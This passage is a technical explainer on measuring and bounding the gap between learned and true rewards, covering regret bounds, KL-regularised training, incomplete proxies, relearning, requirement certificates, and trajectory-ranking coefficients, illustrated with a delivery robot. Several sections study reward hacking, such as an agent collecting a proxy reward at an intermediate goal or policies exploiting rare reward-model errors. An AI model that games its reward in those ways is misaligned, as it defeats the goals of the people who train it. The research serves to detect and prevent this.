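A held-out test might not reveal the problem. If the developers test the reward model on 1,000 routes drawn at random, there is a 37% chance that the sample leaves out the laboratory route, in which case they measure an error of zero.

### When a small error is enough

Fluri and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's expected test error is low enough, the worst-case regret is low too. But they also prove that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high.

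Both results are easy to see for an agent that makes a single choice. Let $D(a)$ be the share of the data that concerns option $a$, and let $\varepsilon = \sum_a D(a)\,|\hat{R}(a) - R^*(a)|$ be the average error. The agent picks $\hat{a}$, the best option under the learned reward, while $a^*$ is truly the best. Since $\hat{R}(\hat{a})$ is at least as high as $\hat{R}(a^*)$,

$$\text{Regret} \le |R^*(a^*) - \hat{R}(a^*)| + |\hat{R}(\hat{a}) - R^*(\hat{a})| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{D_{\min}}$$

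where $D_{\min}$ is the smallest share of the data that any option has. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $D_{\min}$ is 0.001, so the limit is 10, which is exactly the robot's regret.

For a given dataset, the limit falls in proportion to the error, so the developers would need an average error of 0.0001 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 here. The limit also rises as the rarest option gets rarer, if the error stays the same. If the laboratory route made up one in a million examples, the same guarantee would require an average error of 0.0000001, and if the route never appeared, no error would be small enough to give that guarantee.

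The same reasoning works for an agent that acts over many steps if the data cover every combination of state and action. The limit becomes $2\varepsilon / ((1-\gamma) D_{\min})$, which is 200 times $\varepsilon / D_{\min}$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Full coverage is unrealistic for a language model, because the model can write vastly more responses than any dataset contains.

Small reward errors can do more harm over time because an agent can collect a mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the agent should pass through an intermediate goal to reach a final goal with a large reward, $M$, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward also gives a small reward for the intermediate goal, the agent can stay there and collect an average of $M/20$ per step, which is more than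 it gets by finishing the task.

On the other hand, a large error can be harmless. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a gridworld in which a second goal block badly distorted a learned reward's outputs, but the reward still produced a good policy. Another learned reward closely matched the true one on its training transitions, but in a changed environment it would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, for a true return of 0. The developers could not have predicted from test error on the original data which outcome to expect.

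One remedy is to measure the error on the behaviour that the optimised policy will produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model with importance weighting, which gives more weight to examples that the new policy is more likely to produce. This helps if the data contain some such examples. But if nobody rated the laboratory route, weighting cannot correct its reward, and the developers would have to collect new ratings as the policy changes.

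### Does regularised training prevent the problem?

Developers of language models do not usually let the optimiser run freely. They add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat{R}(y)] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

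where $y$ is a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{\hat{R}(y)/\tau}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as exponential tilting of the reference policy.

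Suppose the robot's starting policy takes all 1,000 routes equally often. The laboratory route now has a true cost of 11 and a learned cost of 1, while the other routes still cost 6. The learned cost is again off by 10 on 0.1% of the data.

| Price of moving, $\tau$ | Share of trips through the laboratory | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 4.78 |
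| 0.25 | 100% | 5.00 |

A high penalty weight keeps the regret small. However, the penalty works on learned rewards, so it would hold back a route that really was better by 5 just as much. At a weight of 2, the robot would take such a route on only 1.2% of its trips. Developers who want training to achieve much have to lower the weight, which brings the mistake back.

Fluri and colleagues show that problems like those of unregularised training persist under the kind of regularisation used for language models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, the optimal policy can reach arbitrarily high true value as developers weaken the regularisation. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high learned reward while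 being no more useful than the starting model.

As an example of a heavy tail, suppose the reward model overrates one in every $10^{12}$ of the starting model's responses by a million. A policy that writes such a response once in every 1,000 gains 1,000 in average learned reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02, and it behaves like the starting model the other 99.9% of the time. If errors of that size were far rarer, the KL penalty would outweigh the gain.

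Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is some reassurance about those models, but they warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed. Their finding doesn't contradict Fluri and colleagues' negative result, because Fluri and colleagues ask whether a harmful data distribution exists, while Kwa and colleagues ask what happens for a given shape of error. A developer would need to know both how the errors are distributed and how strongly training will optimise the learned reward.

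### Proxies that leave something out

A reward can also be exactly right about everything it includes but leave out other things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy reward that covers only $J$ of them. The robot keeps increasing the proxy reward, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes.

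They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four scores: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these scores can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

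Suppose no score can fall below 0, and the system starts with scores of 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. But the robot keeps taking resources from the attributes that the proxy omits, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. If they had checked the proxy against data from the early period, they would have found that it tracked the true value well.

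Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles at one state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Their main theorem gives a condition under which this is certain to be bad. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states with a true value of at least $u$ must be compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Then, for any incomplete proxy that increases with each attribute it covers, optimisation eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is both necessary and sufficient. It holds, for example, when each further increase in an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses, and some further technical requirements are met.

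The theorem concerns optimisation that runs to its end, so stopping early can help. A person can also update the proxy at each state, choosing the $J$ attributes through which one more unit of resources would add the most true value. If the robot wastes nothing, a small enough step will then increase the true value. In the example, this method would start with revenue and engagement and stop at 5 each, where all four attributes matter equally. But the person needs to know how much the omitted attributes matter, and has to intervene before the robot has gone too far. If the robot can be wasteful, the best guaranteed gain is zero, from switching it off at once.

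Another solution is to keep the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy omits, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when these attributes are numerous and unknown.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

A learned reward that captures the task should train a new agent as well as it trained the original one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing a learned reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and scoring that policy with the true reward. They call the new policy the relearner. The original agent, which they call the sampler, generates the behaviour that people compare during reward learning.

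One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers generated 2,000 preference comparisons per run from the true reward and varied only the sampler's total training time, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners perform worse.

The likely explanation is that the datasets covered different ranges of behaviour. In the 8-million-step example, nearly all of the compared behaviour already had a high true reward, whereas the 1-million-step data covered the whole range of rewards. A relearner starts out moving at random, and the 8-million-step data has few comparisons to guide it from there.

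A second experiment looked more closely at the learned rewards, using a 20-by-20 grid with an inner and an outer half and a narrow gap between them. The agent was supposed to stay in the inner half. When the reward came from a single neural network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Samplers had seldom visited the outer half, and the network gave some places there spuriously high rewards. When the researchers averaged five networks trained on different resamples of the data, these false rewards shrank and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well either way, so testing them would not have revealed the difference.

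The tasks were simple and the preferences were synthetic, which limits the evidence. In a smaller grid, longer training did not noticeably hurt the relearners, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew.

Training a new policy on a learned reward sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct proxy rewards, then trained new policies on them. These policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward, so they recommend using the same number of steps for both.

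Relearning failures may not matter when deciding whether to approve one frozen policy, because its operators can discard the reward. They matter when a developer retrains the robot with a larger network or a better algorithm and assumes the reward's earlier approval still holds. Approval of a reward would have to name the method and amount of training, as well as the operating conditions.

### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

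Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designer fixes the reward in advance, and the agent then learns about its environment and finds the policy that maximises that reward.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the value of a policy chosen without any information, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other, which they take to be much lower, is the value that results when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal. A catastrophe is a result below a threshold $v$ somewhere between the two. To avoid one on average, the learned reward must contain at least this much information about the true reward, in bits:

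$$I(R^*; \hat{R}) \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation, and $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. The designer has to pick out a long list of safe outcomes, because each one will probably turn out to be unattainable.

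The size of the bound depends heavily on $u$ and $p$. With $v = 0.5$, $u = 0.001$ and a $p$ of one in a million, the bracket is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not absurd. Marklund and colleagues have far larger figures in mind, saying that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket grows with the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description if many outcomes are safe. The main question is therefore how rare safe outcomes are among everything a capable agent could bring about, which the theorem takes as given.

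It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. People's preferences are far from independent, since someone who dislikes one wet corridor probably dislikes the next. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share the same reward and assumes independence only between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would stay very large if similar outcomes were about equally attainable.

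They also prove that optimising an imperfect reward can help. Under a mild condition, any amount of information, however small, is enough for some proxy and some degree of optimisation to beat the uninformed policy. They again limit optimisation with a KL penalty. The proof does not show how to find the right degree for a real system. They also leave open what happens with systems that are trained for a limited time and then frozen, which include many of the agents that people now have to approve.

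### Many requirements in place of one reward

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace the single reward with a family of proxies, which they treat as separate requirements. Each consists of a loss $\ell$ (a penalty between 0 and 1), a distribution $D$ of situations to test it in, and a threshold $c$ for the highest acceptable average loss. If $T$ is the distribution from which requirements are drawn, the aim is to minimise the chance that a random requirement is violated:

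$$\Pr_{(\ell, D, c) \sim T}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(\pi, x)] > c\,\right]$$

Exceeding a requirement gives the agent no extra credit, so good results in ordinary conditions can't make up for failures elsewhere. The delivery robot that took the right route on 95 dry trips out of 100 would fail a separate requirement for trips past wet patches.

The paper's certificate works as follows. The assessor draws $n$ requirements at random, tests the finished agent in $k$ fresh situations for each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold on all of them. Suppose an agent violates more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$. It passes with a probability of at most $\delta$ if

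$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil, \qquad n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

| Share $\varepsilon$ | Margin $\gamma$ | False-pass limit $\delta$ | Requirements | Situations for each | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 5% | 60 | 35 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 5% | 600 | 139 | 83,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% | 9,211 | 3,466 | 31.9 million |

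Testing an agent's behaviour against requirements is closer to a condition for deployment than a bound on reward error is. The assessor doesn't need to know the true reward or assume anything about how the agent was trained. The tests also apply to the agent's behaviour after optimisation, so exploiting a loophole in its reward doesn't help it pass, as long as some requirement covers the harm.

The second row could suit a software assistant whose mistakes are easy to undo, but it would be a weak basis for approving a car, because a margin of 0.05 could leave a 5% collision rate undetected in the hazards that a requirement describes. With a margin of one in a million, the formula gives about 350 billion situations per requirement. If the threshold is zero, so that a single collision means rejection, the same margin needs only about 700,000, which is still a lot of driving when there are hundreds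 of requirements.

The share $\varepsilon$ is also a problem because the certificate weights requirements only by their probability of selection. If the agent violates only a collision requirement with a 0.5% chance of selection, the theorem allows it to pass up to 22% of the time under the second row's settings. An assessor can avoid this by always testing the critical requirements and drawing only the rest at random.

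The guarantee also assumes that the agent was fixed before the test. If developers keep submitting new bad agents until one passes, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that one passes within 20 attempts is 64%. An accepted agent also doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance depends on what proportion of the candidates were good.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a mis-alignment gap, the difference between an agent's average violation across all requirements and its average on those used in training. Estimating the gap to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of fresh requirements proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and they prove that no method can manage with fundamentally fewer in the worst case. A small gap is not enough for approval, because an agent may do equally badly on both sets.

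The paper also offers a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the agent fails. Under strong assumptions, including that ordinary training can find a good model for any weighting, the method produces a random mixture of models that meets every training requirement on average, though an individual model in the mixture may violate one. It is still an open question how many training requirements an agent must meet before it can be expected to meet new ones.

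These guarantees depend on the distribution $T$, which somebody has to construct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but note that it might miss the same things as the agent under test. If the assessor and the generator both overlook wet floors, the delivery robot could pass all 600 requirements and still take route A.

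## How can the gap be measured when nobody can write down the true objective?

Most developers have no true reward to compare a learned one against. But people who can't assign a numerical penalty to a wet patch can often say which of two trips they prefer. Several measures therefore rank the same behaviours twice, once by a person's judgement and once by the reward under test, and compute how well the rankings agree.

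Reward designers seem to need such a check. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that experts typically judge how good each action is on its own, although a learning agent maximises total reward, and that this leads them to specify the wrong task.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person compares pairs of trajectories, such as recordings of whole trips, or pairs of lotteries over trajectories, such as a car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time. The person can skip pairs or declare ties. The reward being tested gives a second ranking of the same pairs, based on expected return.

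The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (complete agreement).

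Whole trajectories matter here because, as *LEMUR* (2026) points out, a learned reward can correlate well with the true reward state by state and still rank trajectories in the wrong order.

### Four routes by hand

Suppose the delivery robot's building gains a fourth route, D. It takes 5 minutes and has no wet patches, but it crosses a loading bay full of forklifts, which the person considers as bad as a 100-minute delay. One robot has learned the right weights except that its penalty for the bay is only 10. Another has the right penalty for the bay but a penalty of only 1.9 for a wet patch.

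| Route | Cost to the person | Cost with a bay penalty of 10 | Cost with a wet-patch penalty of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A | 9 | 9 | 5.9 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 13.9 |
| D | 105 | 15 | 105 |

The person's ranking is B, A, C, D. Four routes make six pairs: BA, BC, BD, AC, AD and CD. The robot with the low bay penalty ranks them B, A, D, C, so it disagrees only on CD. With no ties, its coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. The robot with the low wet-patch penalty ranks them A, B, C, D and disagrees only on BA, so its coefficient is also 0.67.

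The robot with the low wet-patch penalty takes A instead of B on every trip, for a regret of 3. The robot with the low bay penalty makes no mistakes until somebody closes A and B for cleaning. It then drives among the forklifts instead of taking the slow route, for a regret of 88. The coefficient is the same for both robots because it counts reversed pairs regardless of how much each reversal matters.

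### Which changes leave the coefficient alone

Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential shaping never changes the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair share a starting state or a distribution of starting states. Shaping then shifts both returns in a pair by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. If the starting distributions differ, some potential will reverse the pair's ranking, so an assessor should only ask people to compare trips that begin in the same place.

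Multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant to every step also leave the coefficient unchanged, but the proof assumes a task that never ends, and delivery trips do end. Adding a bonus of 2 per minute to the person's own reward gives totals of −1 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so C, the slowest trip, is now the best.

Redistributing reward over next states without changing its expected value doesn't affect which policy is best, but it can change the coefficient when people rank single recordings. If the floor is equally likely to be wet or dry, a reward of −10 for wet and 0 for dry ranks the dry recording first, while a reward of −5 for both ties them.

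### Does the number help people choose a reward?

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was a small grid world where an agent has to eat and drink, and its score is the number of steps it spends without hunger. Each participant chose between pairs of reward functions in four rounds under each of three conditions. They saw the reward functions alone, the functions with their TAC values, or the functions with their TAC values and a plot of where the rankings differed.

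| Condition | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

Both effects are large for such a small sample, and both are statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It also leaves out the time needed to produce the ranking.

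In most pairs, one reward was much better than the other. In 11 of the 12, agents trained with one reward averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, while those trained with the other averaged 30 to 52. Participants also consulted a "domain expert" ranking of 12 trajectories, which the researchers derived from the task score rather than from a person's judgment. The same score determined which reward was the better choice. The study is therefore good evidence that practitioners can use a correct ranking, but it doesn't test whether people's rankings are correct.

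A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used real judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander and chose the better landing in each. Another 11 practitioners then tuned eight reward weights. Five saw only the returns for each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. The group with the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload. The difference in landing rates is only just significant (p = 0.042). The average and standard error for the five without the coefficient, both 0.20, are what one near-perfect participant and four complete failures would produce, so one more success in that group would have changed the result considerably.

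### How many comparisons are enough?

In the grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, which one person can rank in an afternoon.

Harder tasks may need more preferences. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to discard bad rewards for a racing game before training on them for days. Only after about 100 preferences was the coefficient comfortably better than chance at predicting which of two rewards would train the preferred driver. Their runs collected at most 40, so they concluded that the filter had probably had little effect.

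Ten people who knew the game also judged pairs of races, and they agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the agreement rate, minus 1, which gives 0.57. A reward that reproduced one judge's choices exactly would therefore score only about 0.57 against another judge's, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used 500 trajectories per task and a known reward in place of the person. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27. A reward fitted to a language model's answers to preference questions, based on the same description, scored 0.85. They prefer TAC to training a policy and scoring it, partly because TAC takes less computation and partly because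 it covers the whole ranking instead of only the behaviour at the top.

### When a person's ranking doesn't follow any total

TAC relies on the assumption that people who share the reward's values would rank trajectories by total reward. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* finds this assumption flawed for short segments of behaviour and proposes that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available decisions. A person may prefer a robot that handles a flooded corridor well to one that moves slowly down a dry corridor, even though the slow robot collects more reward. TAC would then give the correct reward a lower score because its ranking differs from the person's.

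Comparing whole trips from the same start largely avoids the problem. The best achievable total is the same for each trip, so ranking by regret and ranking by total give the same order, except when chance affects the results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* likewise simulated preferences over whole trajectories, avoiding partial totals.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can't express some orderings over trajectories. Suppose a person wants a robot to leave a ward by the door it came in through. East–east and west–west should both rank above east–west and west–east. But if the robot's state doesn't record which door it used, the two good trips together contain exactly the same steps as the two bad ones. The two pairs must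 then have equal total reward, so the good trips can't both rank above the bad ones, and even the best possible reward would score below 1.

### The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient

TAC may also be too coarse to separate a good reward from a mediocre one. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which builds a longer ranking from simple comparisons. Its input is a set of trajectory pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected trajectory from the same start.

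The method assumes that an optimal expert produced all the preferred trajectories. From these it estimates the expert's action values $Q^E(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaving as the expert would. It alternates between adjusting $Q$ to score the expert's actions as far as possible above those of a practice policy, and moving the practice policy towards actions with a high $Q$.

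Next comes a chain of policies. The first, $\pi_1$, imitates the rejected trajectories. Each later policy shifts probability towards actions that the expert's values favour:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\hat{A}_k(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \hat{A}_k(s,a) = Q^E(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_k}\left[Q^E(s,a')\right]$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the steps smaller. Wang and colleagues proved that, with exact values, each policy in the chain is better under the unknown true reward than the one before it, and that the chain ends at the expert.

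The assessor then runs a selection of these policies from each starting state and ranks them by the total candidate reward each collects. PPAC is the average Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order of the chain. Spearman correlation is the ordinary linear correlation applied to ranks. For four routes with one neighbouring pair swapped, it is 0.8, while the Kendall correlation is 0.67, so PPAC and TAC scores are not on the same scale.

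Wang and colleagues tested five rewards of decreasing quality in a grid world, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. TAC gave the same scores in both tasks.

| Reward under test | TAC | PPAC, door and key | PPAC, running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy of the true reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
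| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the rewards much better than TAC, but the comparison puts TAC at a disadvantage. The trajectories came from only two sources, a fully trained agent and a half-trained one, and almost any reward related to the task would rank the fully trained agent higher. Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling qualitatively different behaviours, and TAC might have detected the large bonus with such a sample.

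The assumption that the expert is optimal is a bigger worry. It held in these experiments because the experts were agents trained on the true reward. In ordinary preference data, the preferred trajectory is only the better of two. If the delivery robot's user only compared A with C, the method would treat A as optimal and build a chain from C to A. The true reward would score 1, but so would a reward with a wet-patch penalty of 0.5, which makes the robot choose A over B.

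Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score supports a reward only in situations the trajectories cover, and that with little data the value estimates may be too inaccurate to guarantee that the policies in the chain improve. The assessor also has to run those policies, including the one that imitates rejected behaviour, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real setting such as a hospital corridor.

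### What a high coefficient can hide

The robot with the low bay penalty scored 0.67, which might have made an assessor suspicious, but the same swap at the bottom of a longer list barely changes the score. With one reversed pair, TAC is 0.97 for 12 trajectories and 0.9996 for 100. Swapping the worst two policies in a chain of 20 leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.998. People usually want the most dangerous behaviour ranked last, so a reversal there matters most to them, yet it is hard to detect from the score of a long list.

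A reward function with a perfect TAC score can still produce a dangerous agent, because TAC compares only the order of outcomes, not how much worse one is than another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of a reward worth 10 for a successful drive, −5 for staying parked and −10 for a crash. These outcomes are in the right order, so TAC over the three is 1. But driving with one success for every three crashes has an average reward of −5, the same as staying parked, so the agent would choose to drive whenever its chance of success was above 25%. The paper converts this break-even point into kilometres per crash, which an assessor can compare with the record of human drivers.

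It helps to include lotteries, meaning chance mixtures of outcomes, in the list. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, success is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once is worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. A person would probably reverse that ranking, which would lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.67.

Training a reward to maximise the coefficient can make the problem worse. The follow-up study did this with Soft-TAC, a smoothed version of the coefficient whose loss flattens when the model is confidently wrong about a pair. This keeps mislabelled pairs from distorting the reward, and Soft-TAC worked well in the racing game. But if the model is confidently wrong about the loading bay, training will barely correct it.

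*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) instead treats every answer as binding and keeps only the reward weights that satisfy all of them. If the person prefers C to D, the penalty for the bay must exceed 12, which rules out the robot with a penalty of 10 however well it does on other pairs. A penalty of 13 would still be allowed, though, and would send the robot through the bay whenever the safe detour took more than 18 minutes. The method therefore generates the next pair of trips so that the answer cuts the remaining range of weights roughly in half. If the person would accept a 60-minute detour to avoid the bay, for example, the minimum rises from 12 to 55. However, a single mistaken answer can permanently exclude the correct weights.

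For a safety decision, a low coefficient is a good reason to send a reward back, but a high one is a weak reason to approve it. An assessor could list in advance the pairs that must not be reversed, such as C and D, and reject any reward that reverses one of them. The assessor should also look at which pairs are reversed. In Muslimani and colleagues' study, 73% of the practitioners liked the condition with the plot best, and some complained that the score alone was too aggregated to base a decision on.

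## Can a short test show that an agent is aligned?

A list of pairs that a reward must not reverse is already a simple alignment test, but the pairs are hard to choose. A short list may miss the one that matters, and a complete list may be endless. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a test, like a driving test, that a person could give to any agent to find out, with as few questions as possible, whether its behaviour fits the person's values.

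### What the test has to achieve

A policy $\pi$ is ε-value aligned in an environment if its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ from every state:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } s \in S$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest return any policy could achieve from state $s$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return of the policy under test. Both are measured by the true objective. Exact alignment means $\varepsilon = 0$.

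The words "from every state" make this much stricter than a limit on average regret. The delivery robot that met a wet patch on 5 trips out of 100 had an average regret of 0.15, but its regret on those 5 trips was 3, so it is not ε-value aligned for any $\varepsilon$ below 3.

The design problem is then to find the smallest set of questions $T$ that meets two conditions:

$$\Pr[\pi \text{ passes } T] \le \delta_{\text{pass}} \ \text{ for every } \pi \text{ that is not ε-value aligned}$$

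$$\Pr[\pi \text{ fails } T] \le \delta_{\text{fail}} \ \text{ for every } \pi \text{ that is}$$

The first condition limits false passes, and the second limits false fails, in which the test rejects a good agent. Both have to hold for each agent separately, so catching many dangerous agents doesn't make up for passing one.

### Turning a reward into inequalities

The exact version of the test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action with the highest expected return under its learned reward. It also assumes that the robot's reward and the person's reward are weighted sums of the same features. The delivery robot fits this description, with minutes and wet patches as its features.

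Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the list of feature totals that an agent collects on average if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards does what is best for the person. Suppose each state has a single best action, $a^*$. A rational robot with learned weights $\hat{w}$ is exactly aligned if and only if

$$\hat{w} \cdot \left[\Phi(s,a^*) - \Phi(s,b)\right] > 0$$

for every state $s$ and every other action $b$. If all the inequalities hold, no single departure from the person's preferred behaviour raises the robot's learned return, and a standard result in reinforcement learning implies that no combination of departures does either. If one of them fails, the robot has a departure that looks at least as good to it, and may take it.

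The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the aligned reward polytope, a region with flat sides. For the delivery robot, with a penalty of $m$ per minute and $p$ per wet patch, the inequalities are strict versions of the two conditions derived from the demonstration of route B in the first section. Route B beats route A when $p > 2m$, and it beats route C when $p > -6m$. If the assessor knows that the robot penalizes delay, so that $m$ is positive, the second inequality follows from the first, and asking whether the robot prefers B to A is enough to separate aligned robots from misaligned ones. If the assessor doesn't know the sign of $m$, the test must also ask whether the robot prefers B to C.

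Larger problems produce many inequalities. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions gives 300, but most usually follow from a few others. To prune the list, a computer takes each inequality and looks for weights that violate it but satisfy all the others. If none exist, it drops that inequality. Each search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

### What to ask the robot

Brown and colleagues proved that several kinds of question can verify exact alignment under these assumptions. The table shows how the robot with a wet-patch penalty of 0.5 would answer them, and ends with a kind of question that is not enough to verify exact alignment.

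| Question | Answer | What the assessor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: what is each feature worth? | −1 per minute, −0.5 per patch | $m = 1$, $p = 0.5$ |
| Rewards: what does each leg of route A score? | −2.5, then −2 | $2m + p = 2.5$ and $2m = 2$ |
| Values: what total remains from the depot along A, and from the wet corridor? | −4.5 and −2 | The first leg scores −2.5, and the rest follows as above |
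| Preferences: which route is better, A or B? | A | $p < 2m$ |
| Actions: which route do you take? | A | $p \le 2m$ |

An assessor who can read the agent's reward weights doesn't need to ask it any questions. Otherwise, each answer about a reward gives an equation in the weights, so the assessor needs about as many answers as there are features. Answers about values can be converted into rewards, because the reward for a step is the value before it minus the discounted value after it. Answers about preferences don't determine the weights, but the assessor only needs to know whether the weights satisfy each inequality.

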